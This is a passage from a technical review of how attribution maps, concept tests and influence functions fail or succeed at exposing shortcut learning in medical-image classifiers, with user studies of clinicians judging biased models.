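Networks can agree more closely than this. Arun and colleagues also trained pairs of networks to mark the disease directly, and their markings had a similarity of 0.976 for pneumothorax and 0.802 for pneumonia. The best attribution method, XRAI, which scores regions instead of single pixels, reached 0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia.

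*Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) reports a similar spread for a transformer, a newer type of network. The similarity of saliency maps between training sessions of the same model varied by method, from 0.116 for Grad-CAM to 0.71 for min-roll-out.

A different experiment shows that similarity can also be high when it should be low. It appears in *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (Adebayo, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes the knee study. Adebayo used small pictures of clothing to compare the maps from a network trained on clothing with those from networks trained on other things. The plain gradient maps from a network trained only on handwritten digits had a similarity of 0.70 to those from the clothing network, but the correlation between how the two sets of maps ranked pixels by importance was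 almost zero (0.0013).

The SmoothGrad figures from these studies show how little an SSIM value means without a reference for the same kind of image.

| SmoothGrad maps compared | SSIM | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty and normal knee models, untagged film | 0.33 | Adebayo and colleagues |
| Two ordinary pneumothorax models | 0.18 | Arun and colleagues |
| Two ordinary pneumonia models | 0.27 | Arun and colleagues |
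| Clothing model and digit model, picture of clothing | 0.54 | Adebayo |

The faulty and normal knee models agreed slightly more than two ordinary chest models did. If normal knee models vary as much as the chest models, the difference CCM picked up is ordinary variation, and even an engineer with a normal model for comparison would learn nothing from it. This is the most likely interpretation, but the chest studies used different networks and films, and may have prepared their maps differently. Only the missing comparison between normal knee models could show whether it is correct.

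The high CCM of guided backpropagation probably has a separate cause. When Adebayo randomized the weights in the upper layers of a trained network, the method's maps hardly changed. A method that responds so little to what the upper layers have learned will produce similar maps for faulty and normal models. This is a real failure to warn the user, and the method's good K-SSD does not make up for it.

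### An unknown tag may still be visible

CCM treats an unknown signal as one that is missing from the films, but a signal can be unknown to the engineer and still appear in them. If her test films came from the same source as the training films, about 26% of them would carry the tag, and a random selection of ten would include at least one tagged film about 95% of the time. She could see the tag highlighted without having known about it, much as DeGrave and colleagues came across the side markers.

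If she instead tested the model on films from her own hospital, perhaps none would carry the tag, and CCM would describe her situation well. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects a visible signal to make maps of films that contain it, and to explain the model's score for the class aligned with that signal. A map that explains the score for grade 4 may not show why the model chooses grade 2.

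The engineer could also see a highlighted tag without recognising it as a fault. The researchers' separate study with 200 participants addresses whether people recognise such faults. K-SSD and FAM-GT are similar, which suggests that the engineer should not rely on the map alone even if she notices the tag. She could remove the tag from some films, paste it onto others, and see whether the grades change. This is in effect how the researchers calculated the spurious score.

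### Concept tests on hands and dogs

Adebayo and colleagues ran concept tests on the hand films and the dog photographs, but not on the knees. They used TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), in which the user collects images that show a concept, such as a wrist or a hospital tag, and trains a simple classifier to recognise that concept from the network's internal features. TCAV then measures how strongly the network's score for a class depends on those features.

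For the hands, the concepts were the wrist, the two forearm bones and three sets of finger joints, which radiologists examine to judge bone age. A radiologist marked these regions. The team used 325 images for each concept and trained each classifier 100 times to guard against chance results. It also used the planted signals as concepts.

The test detected the models' reliance on the tag or the stripes when these were among the concepts, but it did not detect reliance on the blur even when the blur was included. For an unknown signal, the researchers compared faulty and normal models on their scores for the anatomical concepts alone. These scores did not differ significantly for any of the three signals, so a model could use the tag and still appear to use the wrist and finger joints in the normal way.

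The paper describes this last result as "high similarity", which is too strong. The lack of a significant difference does not show that two sets of scores are alike, since a small difference may need more data to detect. The result is still plausible, because a tag model has only the bones to distinguish the four stages that carry no tag. The test also gave fewer false alarms than the attribution maps, as it did not suggest that normal models relied on the planted signals.

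The user must think of the tag before testing for it, which is an obvious weakness. Adebayo and colleagues therefore examined ACE, a method that looks for concepts automatically. It cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as possible concepts. The cutting step isolated the tag as a separate segment in only 25% of the examples, and it was ineffective for stripes and blur. Because ACE groups segments from many images, the tags it did isolate might still form a group of their own. The researchers don't report whether the complete method would have found the tag.

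The concept tests use statistical significance and the map comparisons use SSIM, so their results cannot be compared on one scale. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) later proposed a measure that works for every type of explanation.

### Ranking the training films

Adebayo and colleagues ranked the training films using influence functions, which estimate how the model's error on one test film would change if a particular training film had been given slightly more weight. A doctor might hope that the most influential films for a grade 2 knee would show other grade 2 knees with similar osteophytes.

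These estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so the researchers trained a simpler model to imitate each network and calculated the influence in that copy. The outputs of the copy and the original had a correlation of 0.87, a close but imperfect match. The researchers also compared the rankings for 150 test images with those from two other methods. The average rank correlations were 0.88 and 0.76, so the choice of ranking method probably made little difference.

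Each ranking's score was its class agreement, the share of top-ranked training films in the same class as the test film. In the knee experiment, which used the small network, class agreement was higher in the faulty models than in the normal one for all three signals. An engineer who took high agreement as a sign of quality would therefore prefer a faulty model. The paper calls this "illusory confidence".

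The reason is that the researchers put the tag on every grade 2 training film and on no others. For a grade 2 test film, the share of top-ranked films with the same grade therefore equals the share with the tag. A model that matches tags can fill the top of the list with grade 2 films without comparing any bones. A normal model has to find them by the appearance of the joint, and it will sometimes pick a grade 1 or grade 3 knee because those grades look so similar to grade 2.

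The ranking does contain the evidence the engineer needs. When the test film had the planted signal, more of the top-ranked training films had it too, even for the blur, which the maps and the concept tests had not revealed. But she would have to choose a test film with the signal, look at the top-ranked films themselves instead of their class agreement, and notice what they had in common. That is feasible with a tag, but she could miss a faint blur in the background even when looking straight at it.

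A healthy knee with the tag pasted on would make a better test film than a real grade 2 knee. If tagged grade 2 films then ranked highest, they would match the test film's tag but not its joint or its true grade.

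## Why explanations can miss the tag

The choice of test film matters as much for an attribution map as for a ranking of the training films. On an untagged film, even a map that describes the model perfectly can leave out the tag because of how such maps are calculated.

### How the maps assign importance

Each method starts from *S*(*x*), the model's score for one class on film *x*, and gives a value to every pixel *i*, whose brightness is *x*ᵢ. The plain gradient, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), measures how fast the score changes as the pixel gets brighter:

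gradientᵢ(*x*) = ∂*S*(*x*) / ∂*x*ᵢ

The knee study used the absolute value, so its gradient maps show how strongly a pixel affects the score but not in which direction.

A gradient describes only small changes, and this can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of the function 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, although *x* has produced the whole output. Their own method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image *x*′, usually all black, to the film:

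IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the film. The values for all the pixels add up to *S*(*x*) − *S*(*x*′), so the map divides this difference in score among the pixels.

Guided backpropagation changes how the gradient travels back through the network. Many units in these networks compute max(0, *b*), which lets a positive input *b* through and turns a negative one into zero. If *R* is the gradient that reaches such a unit from the layer above, the unit passes down:

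ordinary gradient: *R* if *b* > 0, otherwise 0

guided backpropagation: *R* if *b* > 0 and *R* > 0, otherwise 0

*Striving for Simplicity* (2014), which introduced the method, describes the result as an "imputed version" of a gradient rather than a true gradient.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works with larger regions. The last convolutional layer of a network holds a set of grids, each recording where one learned pattern appears in the image. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its average effect on the class score, adds the weighted grids and sets any negative totals to zero. In two of the networks the paper discusses, the grids have only 14 by 14 squares, so the map is coarse.

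### A model with two inputs

Suppose that a model's score for osteoarthritis depends on joint damage *j*, which runs from 0 to 1, and on *t*, which is 1 if the film carries a hospital tag and 0 if it does not:

score = 2*j* + 6 max(0, *t* − 0.5)

The tag adds nothing until *t* passes 0.5, which imitates a network that responds to the letters of a tag but not to a slightly brighter corner. The model's score for "healthy" is 4 − 2*j*, and it predicts the diagnosis with the higher score. The table shows the osteoarthritis score and its explanations for a badly damaged joint, with *j* = 0.8.

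| Film | Score | Gradient, joint | Gradient, tag | Integrated gradients, joint | Integrated gradients, tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untagged (*t* = 0) | 1.6 | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Tagged (*t* = 1) | 4.6 | 2 | 6 | 1.6 | 3 |

On the untagged film, both methods give the tag an attribution of zero. The gradient is zero because the tag's term is flat below 0.5, so a small increase in *t* doesn't change the output. Integrated gradients gives zero because the film and the black baseline both have *t* = 0, which makes the factor in front of the integral zero.

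On the tagged film, *t* rises from 0 to 1 along the path from the baseline. The tag's gradient is 0 for the first half of the path and 6 for the second, so it averages 3. The tag's 3 and the joint's 1.6 add up to the score of 4.6.

The other map methods behave similarly. Guided backpropagation gives the same values as the plain gradient because this score has no negative gradients to discard. If a network's last layer had one grid for joint damage and one for lettering, Grad-CAM would highlight the joint and the tag in the ratio 1.6 to 3 on the tagged film, and only the joint on the untagged one.

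SmoothGrad would seldom do better on the untagged film. Adebayo and colleagues used 50 noisy copies of the image, with a noise standard deviation of 15% of the brightness range. The noise would have to exceed 3.3 standard deviations to push *t* from 0 past 0.5, so about 98% of such maps would contain no trace of the tag.

Pasting the tag into the untagged film shows an effect that these maps leave out. The osteoarthritis score rises from 1.6 to 4.6, although the joint is the same. The healthy score stays at 2.4, so the diagnosis changes from healthy to osteoarthritis.

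### A correct map of the wrong film

The zeros for the untagged film are accurate, because the tag was not on the film and so contributed nothing to the score. A sound model with a score of 2*j* would produce exactly the same maps, so a more accurate version of these methods would not help an engineer who has only untagged films.

This also casts doubt on the cause-for-concern measure (CCM) in the knee experiment, which treats similar maps from the faulty and sound models on an untagged film as a failure to warn. In the example, a perfect method would produce identical maps for the two models and so get the worst possible score.

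Explanations of real networks may reveal slightly more about the shortcut. A network that can rely on the tag may learn less about the joint, so that its score contains 0.5*j* instead of 2*j*. Integrated gradients would then attribute 0.4 to the joint instead of 1.6. But software often rescales each map to its own maximum before displaying it, which would hide the difference.

With a black baseline, a map exposes the tag only if the film carries the tag, the map explains the score for the aligned class, and the viewer recognises that the highlighted tag is irrelevant to the disease. Adebayo and colleagues give much the same conditions, but they allow that a viewer might notice something else wrong with the map of an untagged film.

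The films the engineer inspects may, by chance, include none with the tag. If 2% of a hospital's films carry it, the probability that a random selection of 50 includes none of them is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. The engineer would need 149 films for a 95% chance of including at least one, and might then have to spot a single odd map among 149. Software can help by grouping the maps of many films by similarity. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes SpRAy, a method that takes this approach. Grouping the maps will not help if the tag appears only in another hospital's films.

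A map can miss a clearly visible tag, depending on which class it explains. In the example, the score for "healthy" is 4 − 2*j*, which doesn't depend on the tag, so a map of that score gives the tag zero even on a tagged film. Explaining the model's own answer avoids this problem whenever the tag has decided that answer. A map of another grade's score could miss the tag, but a map of that grade's *probability* could still reveal it, because anything that makes grade 2 more probable makes the other grades less probable.

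Guided backpropagation is less sensitive to which grade the engineer chooses to explain. Selvaraju and colleagues show that its maps for "cat" and "dog" in the same photograph are nearly identical. It might therefore highlight a tag for any grade, without showing which grade the tag makes the model more likely to predict.

The choice of baseline can also hide a shortcut. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives exactly zero attribution to every black pixel, so it cannot highlight a black border or the empty corner where a marker is missing. Tsue and colleagues found that a missing marker helped to predict cancer in their mammograms, but an attribution map made with this baseline would have shown nothing there.

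Integrated gradients can reveal a missing tag if the baseline is a tagged film. The tag then gets an attribution of −3 on the untagged film, because its absence lowers the score by 3. Expected Gradients, which DeGrave and colleagues used on COVID-19 films, averages over many baseline films. If 26% of them carried the tag, its average attribution on an untagged film would be −0.78, and the map could show the outline of letters that are not on the film.

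### Concepts and training films

In a concept test, the user supplies the tag in a separate set of examples, so no patient film needs to carry it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced one such test, TCAV. A classifier trained to separate the tag examples from random images represents the tag as a direction inside the network. The test then moves each film's internal features slightly in that direction and checks whether the class score rises. The TCAV score is the share of films in the class whose score rises. To weed out meaningless concepts, Kim and colleagues typically repeat the procedure 500 times with different random images.

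Suppose the example model has an internal feature equal to max(0, *t* − 0.5). Increasing this feature raises the score on every film, tagged or not, so the tag gets the maximum TCAV score of 1. This makes the test a good way to confirm a suspicion, and Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues found that 30 pictures were enough for some concepts.

If the user tests only joint damage, that concept also scores 1, as it would in a sound model. TCAV counts only whether the class score rises, not by how much, so the result for joint damage doesn't show that something else matters more. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues accept that no such method can cover every concept a person might have.

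Influence functions, by contrast, depend heavily on the test film. Retraining the network without each training film in turn would take too long, so *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) estimates each film's influence instead. The estimate combines how the errors on that film and on the test film change with the model's weights, and how sharply the overall training error rises as those weights move away from their trained values.

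The example model has a weight of 2 for the joint and 6 for the tag. Its error on an untagged film does not depend on the tag's weight, so the ranking of training films will mostly reflect the joint. Its error on a tagged film does depend on the tag's weight, so tagged training films can rank highest.

The estimated influence of any one film may be tiny, because about 1,500 training films carried the tag in the knee experiment and leaving out one would barely weaken the shortcut. The estimates also rest on assumptions that deep networks violate, such as that the training error has a single lowest point, although Koh and Liang found them informative in practice.

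### Signals with no place of their own

A map can include a shortcut's full contribution and still fail to show it visibly. The knee images measured 299 by 299 pixels, or about 89,000 in total. Suppose the tag's 3 points are spread evenly over 1,000 pixels of lettering, and the joint's 1.6 points over 10,000 pixels of bone and cartilage. Each tag pixel then has a value of 0.003 and each joint pixel 0.00016. In this example, however, the tag is about 19 times as bright as the joint.

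Now suppose that the same 3 points come from a scanner's noise pattern, which covers the whole film and so adds only about 0.00003 per pixel. The joint is the brightest part of the map, although the scanner contributes nearly twice as much to the score as the joint does. Within the joint, the two contributions add up, so the noise makes the joint look slightly more important than it is.

Blur raises a further difficulty because it is a relation between neighbouring pixels. To measure its effect, one would have to compare the film with a sharp version of itself. Integrated gradients instead compares the film with a black image, which removes the blur along with everything else.

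*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) criticises the usual way of searching for shortcuts with attribution maps because most analyses go through the maps one image at a time and assume that a person can see the shortcut. It proposes an automated, quantitative audit instead.

Even a compact highlight shows only *where* the relevant pixels are. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that a Grad-CAM map can locate a cat without making clear why the network predicted "tiger cat" rather than another kind of cat. A highlight at the edge of a knee joint might mean that the network has detected a bone spur, but it might also mean that the network relies on a side marker placed close to the knee, or on the way one manufacturer's software sharpens bone edges. The sharpening would be especially hard to rule out because it affects the same pixels as the disease.

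### When the map misdescribes the model

All the maps in the two-input example are correct, but a map can also be wrong about the model. A model with a score of 2*j* ignores the tag, so a correct map of a tagged film would leave the tag dark. If the map highlights the tag anyway, the engineer gets a false alarm.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether some saliency methods ignore what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of a network trained on photographs with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back toward the input, and redrew the maps at each stage. If a map depends on what the network has learned, it should change.

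The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers randomised layers of the network, but guided backpropagation produced almost the same map however much of the network was random. The result for integrated gradients depended on how they compared the maps. The outline of a bird stayed visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, and the maps remained correlated when they ignored the sign of each pixel's value. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately.

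In "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps", networks trained on shuffled labels memorised the labels of over 95% of their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Their integrated gradients maps of handwritten digits still showed the digit clearly, and an analyst could have taken them for genuine explanations.

With a black baseline, integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its brightness, so a bright shape on a dark background tends to show up in the map even if the gradients are random. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues analysed a network with a single convolutional layer, where the gradient at each pixel depends on which nearby units are active, and that pattern changes at an edge. Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no trained model.

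A hospital tag's white letters on a dark border are bright and sharp-edged, so such maps would highlight them even if the model did not use the tag. This may be why the normal knee models' maps often resembled the ideal map almost as closely as the faulty models' maps did.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues found a similar problem with captions. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with words printed on them, then removed the words to measure how much each network had relied on them. Fifty people used attribution maps to rate how much the picture and the caption mattered to the model. They correctly identified which mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In one case, a network relied mainly on the picture of the cab, but people thought the caption mattered more. Across the study, participants were very confident about as often when they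 were wrong as when they were right.

### Disputes over the randomisation test

Some of the maps may have stayed unchanged because of the test's design rather than a flaw in the methods. In *A Note about* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly replied to an earlier paper from the same project, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). They traced its result to the choice to ignore the signs of the attributions and the choice to count pixels whose attributions the baseline guaranteed to be zero. Once they corrected for both, integrated gradients maps from the trained and random networks were uncorrelated. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* followed later that year and reported results with and without signs. The objection is sound, but it helps only a viewer whose map displays the signs. Sundararajan and Taly say that more work is needed on how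 people interpret the difference.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that every method that backpropagates the gradient unmodified was sensitive to randomisation. Guided backpropagation is not one of these methods.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, defend even guided backpropagation. In a picture of a single digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a trained network and a random one may both produce a map of it. The similarity then comes from the task, not the method. They therefore built pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a geometric shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps from both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the object each network was trained to name, while the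 maps from a random network looked different.

Their pictures are a fair analogy for a film with a joint and a tag, and the result shows that guided backpropagation can distinguish some models. However, their evidence is mainly example maps, and each network had a simple task that it could solve using only one of the objects. They do not dispute that a method which ignores the model is useless for finding the model's faults.

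Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) give the most detailed criticism of the randomization test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They prove that a map of pure noise would do extremely well on it. Low similarity, often measured by SSIM, counts as a good result, and two unrelated noise maps have almost no similarity. Plain gradients may pass partly because they are noisy. The same objection applies to the CCM and the false alarm measure in the knee experiment, since both treat low SSIM as a good result.

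Binder and colleagues also show that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the output cannot depend on it, so a correct map will leave the grass dark before and after randomisation. Some networks have connections that bypass individual layers. In one of these, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated after the team randomised a layer, so a faithful map should stay similar too.

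The team did this analysis because the randomisation results conflicted with those of another kind of test, in which they covered parts of the image and measured how well the maps predicted the change in output. Guided backpropagation clearly did better in that test than the plain gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of the ranking from randomisation. Covering parts of an image has its own weakness, because it produces pictures unlike any in the training data. But the disagreement is large enough that neither test should be used alone to choose a method.

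Researchers still use randomisation, usually as one check among several. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of a network and found that the maps from one new method, SplitLRP, barely changed, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) randomised an entire network, and the correlation between maps before and after was only 0.28. These figures do not show which method is better, because under Binder and colleagues' argument, maps should change less when the lower layers remain intact.

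In a 2009 experiment, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found "activity" related to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining networks are open to similar errors, and that researchers should routinely compare each finding with what the same method produces on a randomised copy of the network.

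The engineer could compare her knee model with a randomised copy without training a second model. If a tag is equally bright in the maps from both, the highlight is no evidence that her model uses the tag. If the tag is bright only in her model's map, she has better reason to suspect a shortcut.

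## Whether people reject a faulty model when shown explanations

An explanation that exposes a shortcut protects patients only if the person who sees it rejects the model. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether people do this by having 200 participants judge normal and faulty dog-breed classifiers.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups and warned only one about possible spurious signals. Participants saw the model's predictions with SmoothGrad maps, TCAV concept scores, the most influential training images, or no explanation. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

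### The ratings

The table gives the median rating in each condition. Asterisks mark results the paper reports as statistically significant. The significance tests compared means, so a rating can have an asterisk even if its median matches that of the group without an explanation.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
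|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Training images | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only the warned participants who used TCAV rejected the faulty model. A median rating of 3 is the middle of the scale and therefore neutral on deployment, so only a median of 2 counts as rejection. This is a reasonable standard for a safety check, because a hospital has to decide whether to use a model, and hesitation alone does not prevent its use.

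However, the standard leaves out a real effect. Without a warning or an explanation, participants gave both the faulty and the normal model a median rating of 4, so the predictions alone did not lead them to rate the faulty model lower. Each type of explanation lowered the faulty model's median to 3. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the normal model stayed at 4, which suggests that participants noticed something wrong with the faulty model in particular. With training images, the normal model also dropped to 3, so the images may have made participants doubt any model.

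A median of 3 could mean that most participants were undecided, or that they were split about evenly between deploying the model and rejecting it. An undecided engineer might run more tests, but one who would deploy the model has missed the fault.

TCAV may have done best after a warning because it shows a score for each named concept. A participant who has been warned about a tag only has to notice a high score for "tag", whereas one looking at a SmoothGrad map still has to judge whether a bright patch matters.

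### An earlier study with clearer rejections

The design came from a smaller study by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020). *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* asked 54 people, most of whom had experience with machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The faulty model had been trained on images in which each of ten dog breeds appeared against its own background, such as a blue sky for Chihuahuas. Participants saw photographs, predictions and attribution maps for four breeds at a time.

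| Attribution map | Normal model, median | Faulty model, median |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 |

The researchers concluded that participants in the earlier study had not convincingly rejected the faulty model, because some still recommended it and the group rejected models with other defects more firmly. But in the 2022 study, they counted the same median of 2 as a rejection when participants used TCAV. By that standard, participants in the earlier study rejected the faulty model when shown two of the three kinds of map, and the paper mentions no warning about backgrounds.

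The questionnaire may have helped participants reject the faulty model. It listed possible reasons for each rating, including that the map did not highlight the expected part of the image, which could have prompted participants to check for this. Most chose that reason for the faulty model. Even so, integrated gradients did not help, and the mean rating with those maps was slightly higher for the faulty model (3.05) than for the normal one (2.81).

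Participants rejected the other defective models mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. A shortcut removes this clue because the model's predictions are mostly right as long as the spurious signal is present.

Both studies used dog photographs, which limits how far their results apply to radiographs. Most people can check a dog's breed but could not check a KL grade. A radiologist knows where to expect an osteophyte and might find a misplaced highlight more suspicious than a layperson would. The later study's 200 participants included 30 machine-learning researchers, 21 practitioners and 52 people with no familiarity with the field, but none took part as clinicians.

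### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

In a randomised study published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest radiograph, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

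Each clinician first assessed two patients without AI, then six more with a model's predictions. The predictions came from a standard model for three of those six patients and from a deliberately biased model for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see attribution maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Researchers had trained it to predict age and presented it as a pneumonia model, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Its maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Michael Sjoding, one of the researchers, said in Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) that another biased model tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight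 patients and that its maps highlighted body fat.

Without AI, the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

If clinicians had recognised the bias and ignored the model, their accuracy should have returned to about 73%. With the maps, it was still 9.1 points lower. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. They estimate that the maps recovered 2.3 points, only about a fifth of the lost accuracy. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a substantial benefit is still possible.

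This result matters for regulation because the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible, so that clinicians can review it. Jabbour told the university that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means. A clinician could see a highlighted collarbone without realizing that the model is estimating age. Pneumonia is also more common in old age, so the diagnosis may seem plausible even when the highlighted area looks odd.

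Age and body weight also differ from a hospital tag because they are properties of the patient and can have some bearing on the diagnosis. A highlighted tag should be easier to recognise as irrelevant, but the study did not test whether clinicians would recognise it. The study also measured individual diagnoses, whereas Adebayo and colleagues asked whether people would deploy the model. A clinician who sees three biased predictions among six has little chance to notice a pattern that an engineer could find in hundreds of films.

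### Trials with mixed results

Some trials have found that explanations help. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest films. With attribution maps, the radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than with the model's output alone, and were more likely to follow its correct predictions and overrule its wrong ones.

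The paper accepts that explanations may not reliably detect a spurious correlation, but argues that they can still help users tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. This distinction is sound. A radiologist can reject a prediction if the map highlights a rib as a lesion. But a model that relies on a hospital tag can classify most films correctly, and catching a few of its mistakes may not reveal that it relies on the tag.

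In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists' accuracy on 912 CT images rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and their reading time fell by 25% when they saw Grad-CAM maps. But they always assessed the scans without the maps first, so some of both improvements may have come from seeing the same scans again.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants' accuracy generally fell when they saw the attribution map and rose again when they saw the model's diagnosis and confidence. Some of them apparently abandoned a correct answer because of the map alone.

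The format of an explanation also affects how much people over-rely on AI. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested 85 healthcare practitioners on chest films with text explanations, attribution maps, or both. Text alone led to significant over-reliance, and adding maps reduced it. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports on a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues, in which radiologists who used language models did best with step-by-step reasoning and were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when given a list of possible diagnoses.

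Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, found that the type of explanation affected physicians' performance and trust even when the physicians were unaware of it. Their 220 participants, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest films with advice from a simulated AI, according to Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports that explanations pointing to features of the film made readers more accurate and more receptive to the advice than explanations based on typical examples. Receptiveness helps only when the advice is right, and Paul Yi, one of the senior researchers, warned in an RSNA press release against relying too much on the computer.

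Explanations can also make doctors more willing to adopt a system. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten nuclear medicine radiologists judged a simulated AI for staging lung cancer. Each of the three kinds of explanation made them more willing to adopt it than they were without one. They said the explanations helped them confirm or challenge its advice, but their willingness to adopt it does not show that they would have noticed a hidden fault.

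Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, and 88% agreed that AI should explain its diagnosis. Across the explanation types tested, 50% of participants trusted false diagnoses. That figure alone does not show that the explanations caused the trust, since clinicians in Jabbour's study also followed biased predictions shown without explanations.

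*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* counts 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that explanations made performance worse. These counts give small and large studies equal weight, and the studies differ in their tasks and methods.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Attribution maps often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Several studies linked concept-based and example-based explanations to better results. The finding for concept-based explanations fits TCAV's advantage in the dog study, but the finding for example-based explanations does not fit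 the results for training images. The reviewers call the evidence "methodologically fragile", so neither comparison is strong evidence.

### What a warning changes

In the dog study, the warning made some participants more cautious but not visibly better at telling the two models apart. With TCAV, the faulty model's median rating fell from 3 to 2, but the normal model's also fell, from 4 to 3, so the gap stayed at one point. With SmoothGrad, neither median changed, and with training images both stayed at 3. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse and could hide a modest improvement, but participants in the TCAV group may have rejected the faulty model as much from general caution as from better detection.

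The participants who received a warning but no explanation did worse. They lowered their rating of the normal model from 4 to 3 and left the faulty one at 4, so they preferred the faulty model. They knew that a shortcut was possible but could check only the predictions, which may well have looked right.

Clinicians who rate a model cautiously may still rely on it when making clinical decisions. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites a 2021 study by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians could express scepticism about AI advice and still rely on it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes evidence that clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice on chest films even when they knew the system was unreliable.

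The same review describes a mammography experiment in which readers were right about 80% of the time when the computer's suggestion was correct. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and 45.5% among very experienced ones.

A general warning that a system is unreliable gives a doctor little to look for. A warning that a pneumonia model estimates age from the bones would be much more useful, because the doctor would know what a highlighted collarbone meant. Jabbour and colleagues compared showing maps with showing none and did not test warnings, so their result leaves open whether a specific warning would have restored the clinicians' accuracy.

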